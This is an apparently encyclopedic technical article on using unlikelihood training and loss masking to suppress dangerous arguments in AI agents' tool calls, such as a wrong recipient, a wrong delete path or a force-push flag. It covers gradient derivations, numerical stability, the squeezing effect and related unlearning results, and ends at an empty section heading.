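# Unlikelihood training and loss masking for dangerous tool-call arguments

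## How a tool call becomes tokens, and how training acts on them

Unlikelihood training and loss masking control what a language model learns from particular pieces of its training text. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability that the model will write a chosen piece. Loss masking leaves the piece in the text for the model to read but excludes it from the score that training tries to improve. Both work on any kind of text. AI agents are language models connected to software such as a mailbox, a file system or a command line. The two methods matter for agents because an agent acts by writing short instructions called tool calls, and a few characters in a call can determine whether it does harm. A *dangerous argument* is a value in a tool call (a path, a flag or a recipient) that makes an otherwise acceptable call harmful.

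Most of what researchers know about these methods comes from experiments on ordinary prose and program code. The main direct test on tool calls is in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, October 2026).

### A tool call is text

A tool call consists of a name and some arguments, usually written in JSON, a text format that stores data as labelled values. Hugging Face's developer guide *Tool use* gives the example of a call named `get_current_temperature` with two arguments, a location ("Paris, France") and a unit ("celsius"). Before a model can read or write such a call, software flattens the whole conversation into one long string. In a worked example from Mistral AI, the string starts with a description of a calculator tool, followed by the user's question (what is 2+2), a marker that announces a tool call, and the call itself, with `2+2` as its argument.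 A separate program extracts the call from the string and runs it. The tool receives whatever argument the model wrote, unless a developer has added a check.

Three invented examples will serve throughout. In the first, a user asks the agent to send a payroll file to a colleague, Ana. The first line below is the right call and the second is the wrong one:

```
{"name": "send_file", "arguments": {"file": "payroll.xlsx", "to": "ana"}}
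{"name": "send_file", "arguments": {"file": "payroll.xlsx", "to": "all-staff"}}
```

In the second example Ana wants to clear out the compiled files in her project, which sit in a folder named `build`. The wrong call stops one step short and deletes the project:

```
{"name": "delete_folder", "arguments": {"path": "/home/ana/project/build"}}
{"name": "delete_folder", "arguments": {"path": "/home/ana/project"}}
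```

The third concerns `git push`, a command that uploads a programmer's changes to a shared copy of the code. With the flag `--force`, the upload goes through even where it overwrites what colleagues have put there:

```
{"name": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "git push origin main"}}
{"name": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "git push --force origin main"}}
```

All six calls are valid JSON and use real tools, so a check of the format alone would pass every one. The delete call is awkward because its wrong version contains no suspicious word. The harm comes from a closing quotation mark where `/build` should be, and the agent has to write closing quotation marks in nearly every call.

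### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A common word is a single token, while a rarer one is split into several, sometimes as small as single characters or bytes, according to the course notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, in which "jumps" might be split into "jump" and "s". Similarly, `ana` may be one token and `all-staff` three. Punctuation takes up tokens too, and some vocabularies combine it with neighbouring characters, so the quotation mark and braces at the end of a call may be a single token. The split varies by model.

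The model writes one token at a time. Its input is the *prefix*, which is everything it has read and written so far: the tool descriptions, the user's request, the results of earlier calls and the opening part of the current one. From the prefix it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and they can be any real number, positive or negative. A function with the name *softmax* turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

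$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy case with a vocabulary of four words. After the prefix "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because the four must add up to one, no probability can fall without another rising.

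A program then picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the prefix, and the model computes probabilities for the next one. Suppose that after `"to": "` the model gives `ana` a probability of 0.97 and `all` a probability of 0.001. Under random sampling, the program picks `all` roughly one time in a thousand, which begins an address that would send the file to the whole company. Under greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most probable token, `all` never appears after that exact prefix. It can still appear after a slightly different prefix, such as one where the request mentions the staff meeting, if the difference makes `all` the most probable token.

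### The loss

Training needs a number that shows how badly the model did on a piece of text. For language models this is the *negative log-likelihood*, which practitioners also know as cross-entropy. For the token $y_t$ that actually comes next in the training text, after the prefix $y_{<t}$, it is

$$-\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The loss is zero if the model is certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as the probability of that token approaches zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and each additional nat of loss means the probability is divided by about 2.7. In the four-word example, the loss is about 0.8 nats if the next word is "all" and about 2.5 if it is "that". The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the losses add up to the negative logarithm of the passage's probability.

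A training step then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. What this does to the logits follows from a short piece of calculus. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit equals that token's probability, minus one if the token is the right one. When "all" is right, its logit therefore gets an upward push of 0.56, while "the", "your" and "that" get downward pushes of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A competitor feels the push in proportion to how probable it already is. (These are pushes on the logits taken one by one. The weights behind them serve every token and every prefix at once, so the logits do not move in exactly these proportions.)

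The methods discussed later depend on *teacher forcing*, a practice described by Jurafsky and Martin. During training, the model predicts each token from the actual training text before it, rather than from its own earlier predictions. A developer can therefore compute the probability, and hence a loss, for any text, including text that the model would hardly ever write.

### Supervised fine-tuning and the loss mask

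A model first learns from a very large amount of web text and similar material. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it further on a much smaller collection of conversations that show the behaviour the developer wants. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that both stages use the same loss function. They differ in their data and in which tokens count toward the loss.

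The usual practice is to count only the tokens that the assistant, meaning the model, is supposed to write. A *loss mask* is a list of zeros and ones, one for each token, that puts this into effect. With $m_t$ as the mask value of token $t$, the loss for a conversation is

$$L = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

*TriPhysBench* (2026), a project on agents that solve physical problems, trains with a loss of this form. Its mask is one for the assistant's reasoning, tool calls and answers, and zero for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), user messages, padding and tool results. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) had already used the same zero-or-one masking for chat models, and *ACC* (2026) treats masking tool results as standard for agents.

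Training leaves tool results out of the loss because a model that learns to predict what a search engine or file system will return learns to make such results up. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) warns that the loss falls smoothly while this happens. The excluded text is often most of the conversation. In a sample conversation in NVIDIA's *Multi-Turn Agent (Tool-Calling) SFT with NeMo AutoModel*, a guide to fine-tuning agents, only 127 of 502 tokens count towards the loss.

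A zero in the loss mask means that the prediction of that token isn't scored, but the model can still see the token. A separate list, the attention mask, controls which tokens the model can look at when it makes a prediction. A tool result masked from the loss stays in the prefix, and the model can use it to predict everything that follows. The tool result also has some influence on the weights, because the model learns to use it when predicting later tokens that do count toward the loss.

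Developers normally give all tokens in the assistant's text the same weight. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), which trains an agent for a physical product, supervises tags and brackets together with the content and gives them no separate weight. If a dangerous argument, such as the recipient of the payroll file, is one token among 127 and the loss is an average, that token carries less than one per cent of the weight, the same as a comma. Some projects, including *Davinci-Tool* (2026), add up the losses in a conversation without dividing by the number of tokens. Long conversations then count more than short ones, but the recipient and a comma in the same conversation still have equal weight.

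The loss mask doesn't have to follow the boundary between assistant and non-assistant text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common variant that computes the loss only on the assistant's final turn, and NVIDIA's software has a setting that keeps the model's reasoning in the prefix but out of the loss. A mask can also single out one argument of one call. But the mask has to be correct. Verma reports that the template that formats conversations for the Qwen3.5 models lacks the markers a popular training library uses to find the assistant's text. The resulting mask can be all zeros, in which case training finishes with a plausible loss curve but teaches the model nothing. Verma proposes patching the template and then checking, before training, that the mask contains some ones.

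### Why a developer would supply bad calls

The obvious way to stop an agent from making a mistake is to let it make the mistake and give that attempt a low score. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more probable. Several popular methods compare each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. If every attempt gets the same score, none differs from the average and the model does not change. *Why2Speak* (2026) notes that this commonly happens both when a model is confidently right and when it is confidently wrong. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the case where every attempt fails and the task contributes nothing to training.

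Rare catastrophic mistakes belong to the other half. Suppose an agent sends the payroll file to `all-staff` once in 10,000 attempts, and a training run covers 1,000 similar tasks with eight attempts at each. The chance that the mistake never occurs in those 8,000 attempts is about 45 per cent. If it never occurs, the agent will still learn from differences in score between attempts, such as those for speed or the wording of the reply, but it will learn nothing about `all-staff`. If it then makes a million such calls in service, it will send the file to everyone about a hundred times.

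More attempts would produce more examples of the rare mistake, but those mistakes could do real damage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a safety violation may be unacceptable even during training. Verma insists that agents train in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the real system, because an agent exploring with real delete access can "fire an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m." A sandbox prevents the damage, but the mistake remains just as rare.

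So the developer writes the mistake down instead. Kovalenko and Redchych take a correct turn from a conversation and apply rules that each produce one kind of error at the same point. One rule changes the value of an argument, and another replaces a request for the user's confirmation with the irreversible action itself. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) also corrupts correct calls, then uses a language model to simulate the error message the tool would have returned. Verma uses logs instead of rules. When two recorded attempts reached the same web page, and an automatic checker passed the action in one and failed it in the other, the two actions form a good and a bad example. Each of these methods can produce a *pair*, which is one prefix with a good continuation and a bad one.

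Supplied attempts, which are written outside the model, suit training methods that learn from fixed text. The common reinforcement-learning methods for language models instead compare the model's new probabilities with its old ones on attempts the model itself produced, and Verma argues that supplied attempts make that comparison meaningless. With any method, a supplied mistake is somebody's guess at how the agent will fail. A developer might write `all-staff` as the wrong recipient, when the agent's real weakness may be confusing two colleagues named Ana.

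### Imitate, ignore or penalise

Once a bad call is in the training text, its tokens need some treatment, and there are three to choose from.

Training can teach the model to imitate the token. This happens by default, since the software treats a bad call in an assistant's turn like any other assistant text and gives it a mask of one. Nobody would choose this for a mistake on its own, but developers who want a model to learn how to recover from mistakes may train it on recordings that contain both the mistake and the recovery. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trains agents for satellite-image tasks on such recordings, warns that a model supervised on every action may learn the errors too.

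Training can also ignore the token. The developer sets the mask to zero on the bad call but leaves the call in the text, so that it is neither imitated nor penalised. This is called *zero-loss masking* here. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) handles failed actions this way. The failed call and the error message stay in the history, and the model learns from the next step. In the second example, the model would read that the call deleted `/home/ana/project` and learn to restore the folder from a backup, without being trained to write that path. Cutting the bad call out of the text would lose that lesson, because the text would no longer show what the recovery was fixing. However, zero-loss masking doesn't train the model to avoid the mistake in the first place, because no term in the loss acts on the early quotation mark.

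The third choice is to penalise the token with a loss that grows with the probability the model gives it. One example is the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the bad token. Kovalenko and Redchych apply such penalties at the exact prefix where the bad action occurs, and only to part of the bad turn, since most tokens in a bad call are harmless and also needed in the good call.

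Ordinary training on the good call, without any bad text, already lowers the probability of `all` whenever it raises that of `ana`, because the probabilities must add up to one. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) makes the general point that cross-entropy doesn't penalize wrong tokens directly and suppresses them only through this constraint. A fair test of any penalty therefore compares it with a model trained for just as long on the good calls alone.

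## The unlikelihood loss and the negated log-likelihood

A developer can penalise a bad token of probability *p* with either of two simple losses. The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − *p*). The *negated log-likelihood*, log *p*, is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so training lowers the token's probability instead of raising it. Both losses fall as *p* falls, and on a single token both change the model in the same direction. But the size of the change can differ by a factor of a thousand or a million for a dangerous argument that the model rarely writes.

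### A cure for repetition

Unlikelihood training comes from work on dull text. Around 2019, a language model that always chose the most probable next word tended to repeat itself. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) give the example of a model that had to continue a sentence about a song in several languages. It alternated between Spanish and Italian, then wrote "Portuguese" until it reached the length limit. In their tests, 44 per cent of the four-word sequences in such text were repeats, against 0.6 per cent in human writing. Welleck and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the likelihood loss, which depends little on which word the model ranks first. Other researchers had suspected the architecture or some property of human language.

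Their remedy adds a penalty to the ordinary loss at each position:

$$L_t = -\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here $y_t$ is the real next token, $C_t$ is a set of tokens that should become less likely, and the weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. To reduce repetition, they put into $C_t$ every token that had already appeared in the passage, except $y_t$.

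This token-level form applies only after human-written prefixes, which seldom repeat a word dozens of times. The sequence-level form applies to text the model generates. The model is given 50 tokens of a real article and generates the next 100, and the loss penalizes each generated token that belongs to a repeated sequence. Welleck and colleagues mixed sequence-level and token-level updates in equal parts, for 1,500 updates in total.

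They tested both forms on a 16-layer model trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. The token-level penalty cut the share of repeats from 44 to 28 per cent, and the sequence-level stage then cut it to 6 per cent. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's text to the old one's in 41 of 50 comparisons.

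A smaller experiment shows a drawback more clearly. Sequence-level training of OpenAI's GPT-2 cut repeats from 51 to 4 per cent and improved perplexity from 20.8 to 18.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles left repeats at 46 per cent but lowered perplexity further, to 15.8. Some of that perplexity gap may come from different amounts of training, but a comparison with only the untouched model would not have shown the gap.

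The choice of tokens also mattered less than one might expect. When Welleck and colleagues penalised a random tenth of the model's own tokens, repetition on their validation text fell from 43 to 25 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when they penalised the repeats. The random version isn't a clean control, because nearly half the text was repetition and random picks would often hit a repeat. Even so, any claim that careful targeting produced a result should be tested against random selection.

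Researchers later applied the loss to other faults, using it in 2020 to reduce contradictions in chat models and make their replies sound more human, according to *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021). Lagutin and colleagues combined the loss with reinforcement learning to address faults such as toxicity, where a classifier can score a whole text but the bad tokens are hard to list. They tested the combination only on repetition, where it cut repeats under greedy decoding in a small GPT-2 from 5.6 per cent to below 1 per cent.

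More recent uses concern reasoning. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) penalises wrong maths solutions to which the model assigns high probability. The penalty added little. The paper's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.8 per cent on six benchmarks without it and 37.0 with it, and both versions reached 41.3 after further reinforcement learning. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) penalises tokens that become more probable when a prompt tells the model to reason carelessly, and reports average gains of 2.3 to 7.5 points at three model sizes. None of these experiments involved training on tool calls, but the mathematics is the same for any token.

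### The two gradients

Let *c* be the bad token, with logit $z_c$ and probability *p*, and let *k* be any other token, with logit $z_k$ and probability $p_k$. Differentiating the softmax function shows how *p* responds to each logit:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_c} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial z_k} = -p\,p_k$$

The slope of −log(1 − *p*) with respect to *p* is 1/(1 − *p*), and the slope of log *p* is 1/*p*. By the chain rule, the slopes of each loss with respect to the logits are the products. For unlikelihood they are

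$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,p_k$$

and for the negated log-likelihood

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = 1-p, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = -p_k$$

Training moves each logit against its slope, so under both losses *c* goes down and every other token goes up, in proportion to the probability it already has. (That proportion decides where the removed probability goes.)

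Multiplying the negated log-likelihood's slopes by *p*/(1 − *p*) gives the unlikelihood slopes. This factor is the odds of the bad token, which is 99 when *p* is 0.99 and one when *p* is a half. Both losses depend on the model's weights only through *p*, so the same factor applies to every weight as well as every logit. For one bad token at one prefix, switching between the losses therefore only changes the step size, by an amount that depends on *p*. When a batch of training text contains several bad tokens, the direction of the step changes too, because each loss emphasizes different tokens.

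In the table, the push is the downward force on *c*. The other tokens together receive an upward push of the same size.

| *p* | Odds | Unlikelihood loss | Unlikelihood push | Negated log-likelihood | Its push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.6 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | −13.8 | 0.999999 |

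Suppose the payroll request mentions a staff meeting, and at that prefix the model gives `all` a probability of 0.99, so it is about to send the file to the whole company. The unlikelihood loss pushes against `all` at nearly full strength, while the negated log-likelihood barely pushes at all. If the probability is one in a million, the strengths are reversed, and the negated log-likelihood pushes at nearly full strength against a mistake the model hardly ever makes. It never stops pushing, because the strength of its push, 1 − *p*, approaches one as *p* shrinks.

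### What unlikelihood adds to ordinary training

Ordinary training on the good call already pushes a bad token down with a force of *p*. Welleck and colleagues show that adding unlikelihood with weight α at the same prefix raises that force to (1 + α)*p*. Setting α to one therefore doubles the force, which is still negligible if *p* is negligible.

Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, measured how quickly ordinary training makes the penalty redundant. The task was to translate English sentences into a formal notation for their meaning. At each position, a program checked the model's 32 most probable next tokens and marked those that would break the notation's rules. With 600 training sentences, ordinary training alone cut the combined probability of the marked tokens from about 14 per cent to below 2 per cent in the first sixth of the run. After a tenth of the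 run, the model trained with the penalty led by 3.6 to 11.0 points on a 100-point accuracy scale, depending on the amount of data. By the end, with 600 sentences, its lead averaged 0.74 points across five runs, and single runs ranged from 4.15 points behind to 5.01 ahead.

With invalid notation, ordinary training had plenty of correct examples at the prefixes where the invalid tokens competed. But if a developer supplies a call with a dangerous argument and no correct counterpart, the penalty is the only training signal at that prefix.

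Zhang's version of the loss also handles several bad tokens at one prefix better than the original sum. It adds their probabilities into a total *m* and uses −log(1 − *m*). Suppose two wrong recipients each have a probability of 0.45 and Ana has 0.1. If each wrong recipient has its own penalty, as in the formula of Welleck and colleagues, each penalty also pushes the other wrong recipient up, so the net downward push on each is only 0.08, compared with 0.45 when the loss uses the combined total.

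### An unbounded loss with a bounded gradient

The unlikelihood loss grows without limit as *p* approaches one, but its gradient stays bounded. Zhang proves that, ignoring signs, the slopes over the whole vocabulary add up to 2*m*, so their total never exceeds two. Some researchers nevertheless conclude from the unbounded loss that it destabilises training. Mu and colleagues argue that the gradient explodes because the slopes for the other tokens contain the factor *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 99 at *p* = 0.99 and keeps growing. But this factor multiplies $p_k$, and the probabilities of the other tokens add up to only 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.99, a competitor with a probability of 0.008 receives an upward push of 0.79, and all competitors together receive 0.99.

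A change of variable shows how the loss can be unbounded while its slope is not. Define the *log-odds* of the bad token as

$$\ell = z_c - \log \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$$

Here ℓ is the log-odds of the bad token against all other tokens combined, in nats. The unlikelihood loss equals log(1 + e^ℓ), which is almost exactly ℓ when ℓ is large. The loss is therefore about 20 at ℓ = 20 and about 40 at ℓ = 40. It keeps growing as ℓ increases, but its slope stays close to one.

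Both losses scale the slope of the log-odds ℓ, which is one on *c* and −$p_k$/(1 − *p*) on each other token. Unlikelihood multiplies this slope by *p*, and the negated log-likelihood multiplies it by 1 − *p*. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which is about tracing a model's answers back to its training text, uses log-odds for the correct token because the ordinary loss leaves almost no gradient once a model is confident. As a penalty on a bad token, log-odds would have the same slope on *c* at every value of *p*.

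Unlikelihood is still not safe to apply everywhere. Mu and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.0001. They penalised every token of long solutions that the model found probable, and most of those tokens were presumably ordinary words and symbols with *p* close to one. That is a better reason for caution than an exploding gradient. Pei and colleagues describe the same problem in their setting, where the tokens with the highest probabilities are mostly punctuation, spaces and fixed phrases, and unlikelihood pushes hardest on them.

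To address this, they pass the loss through a sigmoid function, which turns it into 1/(2 − *p*). The push on *c* becomes *p*(1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*)², which peaks at 1/8 when *p* = 2/3 and falls to zero as *p* approaches 1. That makes sense when nobody has checked which tokens are bad. But a developer who knows that `all` is the wrong recipient needs the push most when *p* is high, and at *p* = 0.99 the sigmoid reduces it from 0.99 to 0.01.

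### When *p* rounds to one

The formula −log(1 − *p*) can fail because of rounding. In the common 32-bit format, the largest number below one is about 0.99999994. Once the bad token leads the rest of the vocabulary by about 17 nats, *p* rounds to one, 1 − *p* becomes zero, and the loss is infinite. The gradient is then infinite or "not a number", and a single update with it can ruin the whole model. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular for training, *p* rounds to one above about 0.998.

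Keeping 1 − *p* from going below a small floor such as 0.00001 prevents the crash, but below the floor the loss is flat and its gradient is zero. The penalty therefore has no effect when the model assigns the bad token a probability very close to 1.

The better method avoids the subtraction. The probability of everything except *c* is the sum of $e^{z_k}$ over the other tokens, divided by the sum over the full vocabulary. Taking logarithms gives

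$$-\log(1-p) = \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j} \;-\; \log \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$$

Both terms are log-sum-exp functions, which standard software computes safely by subtracting the largest logit before taking exponentials. The programmer copies the logits, sets the bad token's entry in the copy to minus infinity, and subtracts the copy's log-sum-exp from the original's. The loss then stays finite for any lead that the number format can represent, and its gradient is the one derived above. When *p* is very small, the two terms are nearly equal and their difference may round to zero, but the error is negligible because the true loss is about *p*.

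### Actions the model almost never takes

The first section's agent sent the payroll file to everyone once in 10,000 attempts. Suppose that this is simply the probability of `all` at every such prefix, and that the developer supplies the bad call and penalises `all` in it. A simplified calculation shows what each loss achieves. Let each training step move the bad token's logit by 0.1 times its slope, and hold all other logits still. After 1,000 steps the probabilities are roughly these:

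| Starting *p* | With unlikelihood | With negated log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴³ |
| 0.0001 | 0.000099 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000009999 | 4 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |

Unlikelihood training reduces a probability of about one half to about one in a hundred, but of a hundred payroll files misdirected in a million calls, ninety-nine would still go out. Each step adds a roughly constant amount to 1/*p*, here 0.1, so when 1/*p* is already 10,000, halving the probability takes about 100,000 steps. Irreversible actions that a model almost never takes are often the ones a developer most wants to prevent, and this loss has next to no effect on their first token.

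The negated log-likelihood has the opposite fault. It keeps falling by the same amount for every further nat of reduction in the log-probability, even though nobody needs a probability as low as 10⁻⁵⁰. Because a real network has shared weights, lowering one logit also changes others. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves under mild assumptions that, at every layer, the size of the gradient of a token's log-probability lies between two fixed multiples of 1 − *p*. Rare tokens therefore cause the largest changes throughout the network. In the paper's experiment on logic puzzles, updating only the tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of high-probability tokens more than updating the high-probability tokens themselves did.

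Researchers who try to make models forget unwanted text know the negated log-likelihood as gradient ascent. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) notes that they usually stop training after a few passes through the data, because longer training can leave the model practically unusable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a later loss whose gradient shrinks as the unwanted text becomes less likely under the model being trained than under a frozen copy of it.

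The size of each weight change also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The calculation above assumes plain gradient descent, where a gradient a thousand times smaller produces a step a thousand times smaller. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) studied the effect in ordinary training, using a simple model of word frequencies. Plain gradient descent left rare tokens within about 0.04 nats of their true frequency on average. RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, put tokens that appeared about once in 500 steps roughly 3.5 nats too low, because it magnified the many small downward pushes between appearances.

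Kar did not test unlikelihood, but Adam's rescaling should apply there too. If a developer trains only on penalties for rare tokens, Adam can scale up their tiny gradients into steps of normal size. If the same updates also include ordinary training on good calls, the larger gradients from that training set the scale, and the penalty becomes negligible. The loss could fall in either case, so the developer has to track the probability of the bad token itself.

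The assumption that `all` has the same small probability at every prefix may also be wrong. An average of one in 10,000 could equally come from a few unusual requests where the model is nearly certain to write `all` and many where it never would. In that case, the unlikelihood loss would work well if the developer found the unusual requests and put them in the training data.

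## Where the removed probability goes

Suppose the developer has found one of those unusual requests, in which Ana needs the payroll file before the staff meeting. After `"to": "`, the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to `all`, 0.30 to `everyone` and 0.15 to `ana`. The remaining 0.05 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Both `all` and `everyone` begin addresses that reach the whole company. But the developer has written only one bad call, to `all-staff`, so the penalty applies only to `all`.

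A penalty lowers the probability of one token, and softmax redistributes the freed probability among the others. If `all` falls to 0.01 and the other tokens share the rest in their old proportions, `everyone` rises to about 0.59 and `ana` to about 0.30. Although `all` is now fifty times less likely, the chance of sending the file to the whole company, through either `all` or `everyone`, falls only from 0.80 to about 0.60.

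The other two examples have the same problem. Git accepts `-f` as a short form of `--force`. If the developer penalises the closing quotation mark after `/home/ana/project`, the model can add a slash before it, and the path still names the same folder.

### Why the likeliest alternative gains most

Both losses raise each of the other logits in proportion to its probability, so the logit of `everyone` rises twice as fast as that of `ana`. Assuming proportional sharing is therefore too optimistic, because it would require all these logits to rise by the same amount. In the first small step, `everyone` takes 72 per cent of the probability that `all` loses, compared with a proportional share of 60 per cent.

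This advantage compounds, because a token that gains probability gets a larger push at the next step. If training moves only these logits, in small steps, then by the time `all` reaches 0.01 `everyone` is at about 0.88 and `ana` at about 0.09. `ana` climbs to about 0.20 at first and then drops below where it started. The chance of sending the file to everyone ends at 0.89, which is worse than before training. (The path is the same for both losses.)

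A short condition explains the reversal. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average logit, weighted by probability. With *p* for the penalised token *c* and $p_k$ for another token *k*, that means

$$p_k > \sum_{j \neq c} p_j^2 - p(1-p)$$

At the start, the right-hand side is about −0.14, so every alternative gains probability. Once `all` has fallen to about 0.19, the right-hand side has risen to about 0.20. The probability of `ana` no longer exceeds it, so `ana` stops gaining. The most likely alternative always gains, because the sum of squares can't exceed that token's probability.

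### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the *squeezing effect*. For a simple softmax classifier with fixed input features, they prove that a training step penalising one class lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other class. They also describe three patterns that usually, but not always, hold: likely classes gain probability while unlikely ones lose it, the effect is stronger when the model is already confident, and it is stronger still when the penalised class was already improbable.

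They show this with a 50-class classifier, taking one large step against a single class in each test. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, the freed probability spread evenly. In the second test, the model gave classes 5 to 11 higher probabilities than the rest. Penalising class 11, the most probable, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and hardly changed the others. In the third test, they used the same model but penalised class 42, which had a probability of only about 0.00001. The probability of class 11 rose sharply and that of every other class fell, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was more pronounced with 1,000 classes.

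In the third case, class 11 gained probability from the other classes, since class 42 had almost none to lose. The same can happen with the payroll file. Suppose `everyone` is at 0.80, `ana` at 0.15 and `all` at only 0.0001. Ten steps of the negated log-likelihood against `all`, with the step size of 0.1 used earlier, raise `everyone` to about 0.9 and cut `ana` to about 0.08. The unlikelihood loss avoids this worst case for the same reason that it fails to suppress rare mistakes.

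Ren and Sutherland also looked for the effect in language models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that uses pairs of good and bad answers. The DPO loss falls as the good answer's log-probability rises relative to the bad answer's, with both measured against a reference model, a frozen copy from before this training. In models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the good answers, the bad answers and rewordings of both all became less likely. The probability moved to the token the model already ranked first at each position. The summed log-probability of those top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

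Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the good and the bad answers before running DPO. This makes the bad answers more probable, so that the penalty falls on probable text. With ChatGPT as the judge, this model's replies won 69 per cent of comparisons with those of the standard recipe after four passes, and with Claude as the judge they won 60 per cent. Before DPO the figure was 47 per cent with either judge. The recipe is unattractive for dangerous arguments because its first stage trains the agent to make the dangerous calls.

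It also failed in a later test. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tried it on a model with 410 million parameters, and the good answers lost 12.2 nats with the extra stage and 11.9 without it. With their own method, which weakens the penalty once the bad answer is improbable, the good answers gained 1.2 nats and unrelated answers lost 1.4 instead of 27.6. The size of the problem varied widely between models. With plain DPO on the same data, the good answers of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model lost only 0.06 nats.

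*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, similarly attributes squeezing to bad answers that are too easy to reject and to their unrestrained gradients, not to preference training as such. But weakening those gradients is a drawback when the bad answer is rare and catastrophic. With the default whole-answer settings of Mouiche and Bahi's gate, a one-token answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would keep less than 1 per cent of its penalty. The gate prevents the damage by mostly stopping further suppression of the answer.

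### Penalising the alternatives too

There is a close parallel to `all` turning into `everyone` in unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular text. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to forget facts about invented authors. One answer it was trained to forget was that Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. Training with NPO lowered the probability of that answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but when asked the question again, the model answered that she mainly writes in English. After training with plain gradient ascent, the model answered a different question by just repeating the word "always".

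To check whether this happened by chance, Li and colleagues sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by likelihood. The most likely answers were also the closest in meaning to the ones they wanted to remove, and both gradient ascent and NPO initially made those answers even more likely. Gradient ascent later ruined the model, while NPO kept raising the probability of those answers.

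Their remedy also penalises the outputs the model would otherwise produce. One version splits the penalty at each position between the unwanted token and the model's own top candidates. The other samples whole high-confidence answers from the model and penalises those as well. The tests used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a combined score for forgetting and retained ability. With 5 per cent of the data to forget, NPO scored 0.53, the token version 0.58 and the whole-answer version 0.60. With 10 per cent to forget, the scores were nearly equal at 0.63, 0.63 and 0.64.

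On questions about hazardous biology, the whole-answer version reduced accuracy from 64 to 26 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. NPO reduced it almost as far, to 27 per cent, but did more damage to the model's general knowledge. On a test of it, accuracy fell from 58 per cent to 54 with the whole-answer version and to 44 with NPO.

In unlearning, everything near the unwanted answer is suspect. In a tool call, however, the model's top candidates for the recipient include `ana`, which the token version would also penalise. A developer can instead list the values known to be bad and penalise their combined probability, as in Zhang's version of the unlikelihood loss, but this only works for the values on the list. In the payroll example, reducing the combined probability of `all` and `everyone` to 0.01 leaves `ana` with at least 0.74.

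### When the model's own ranking helps

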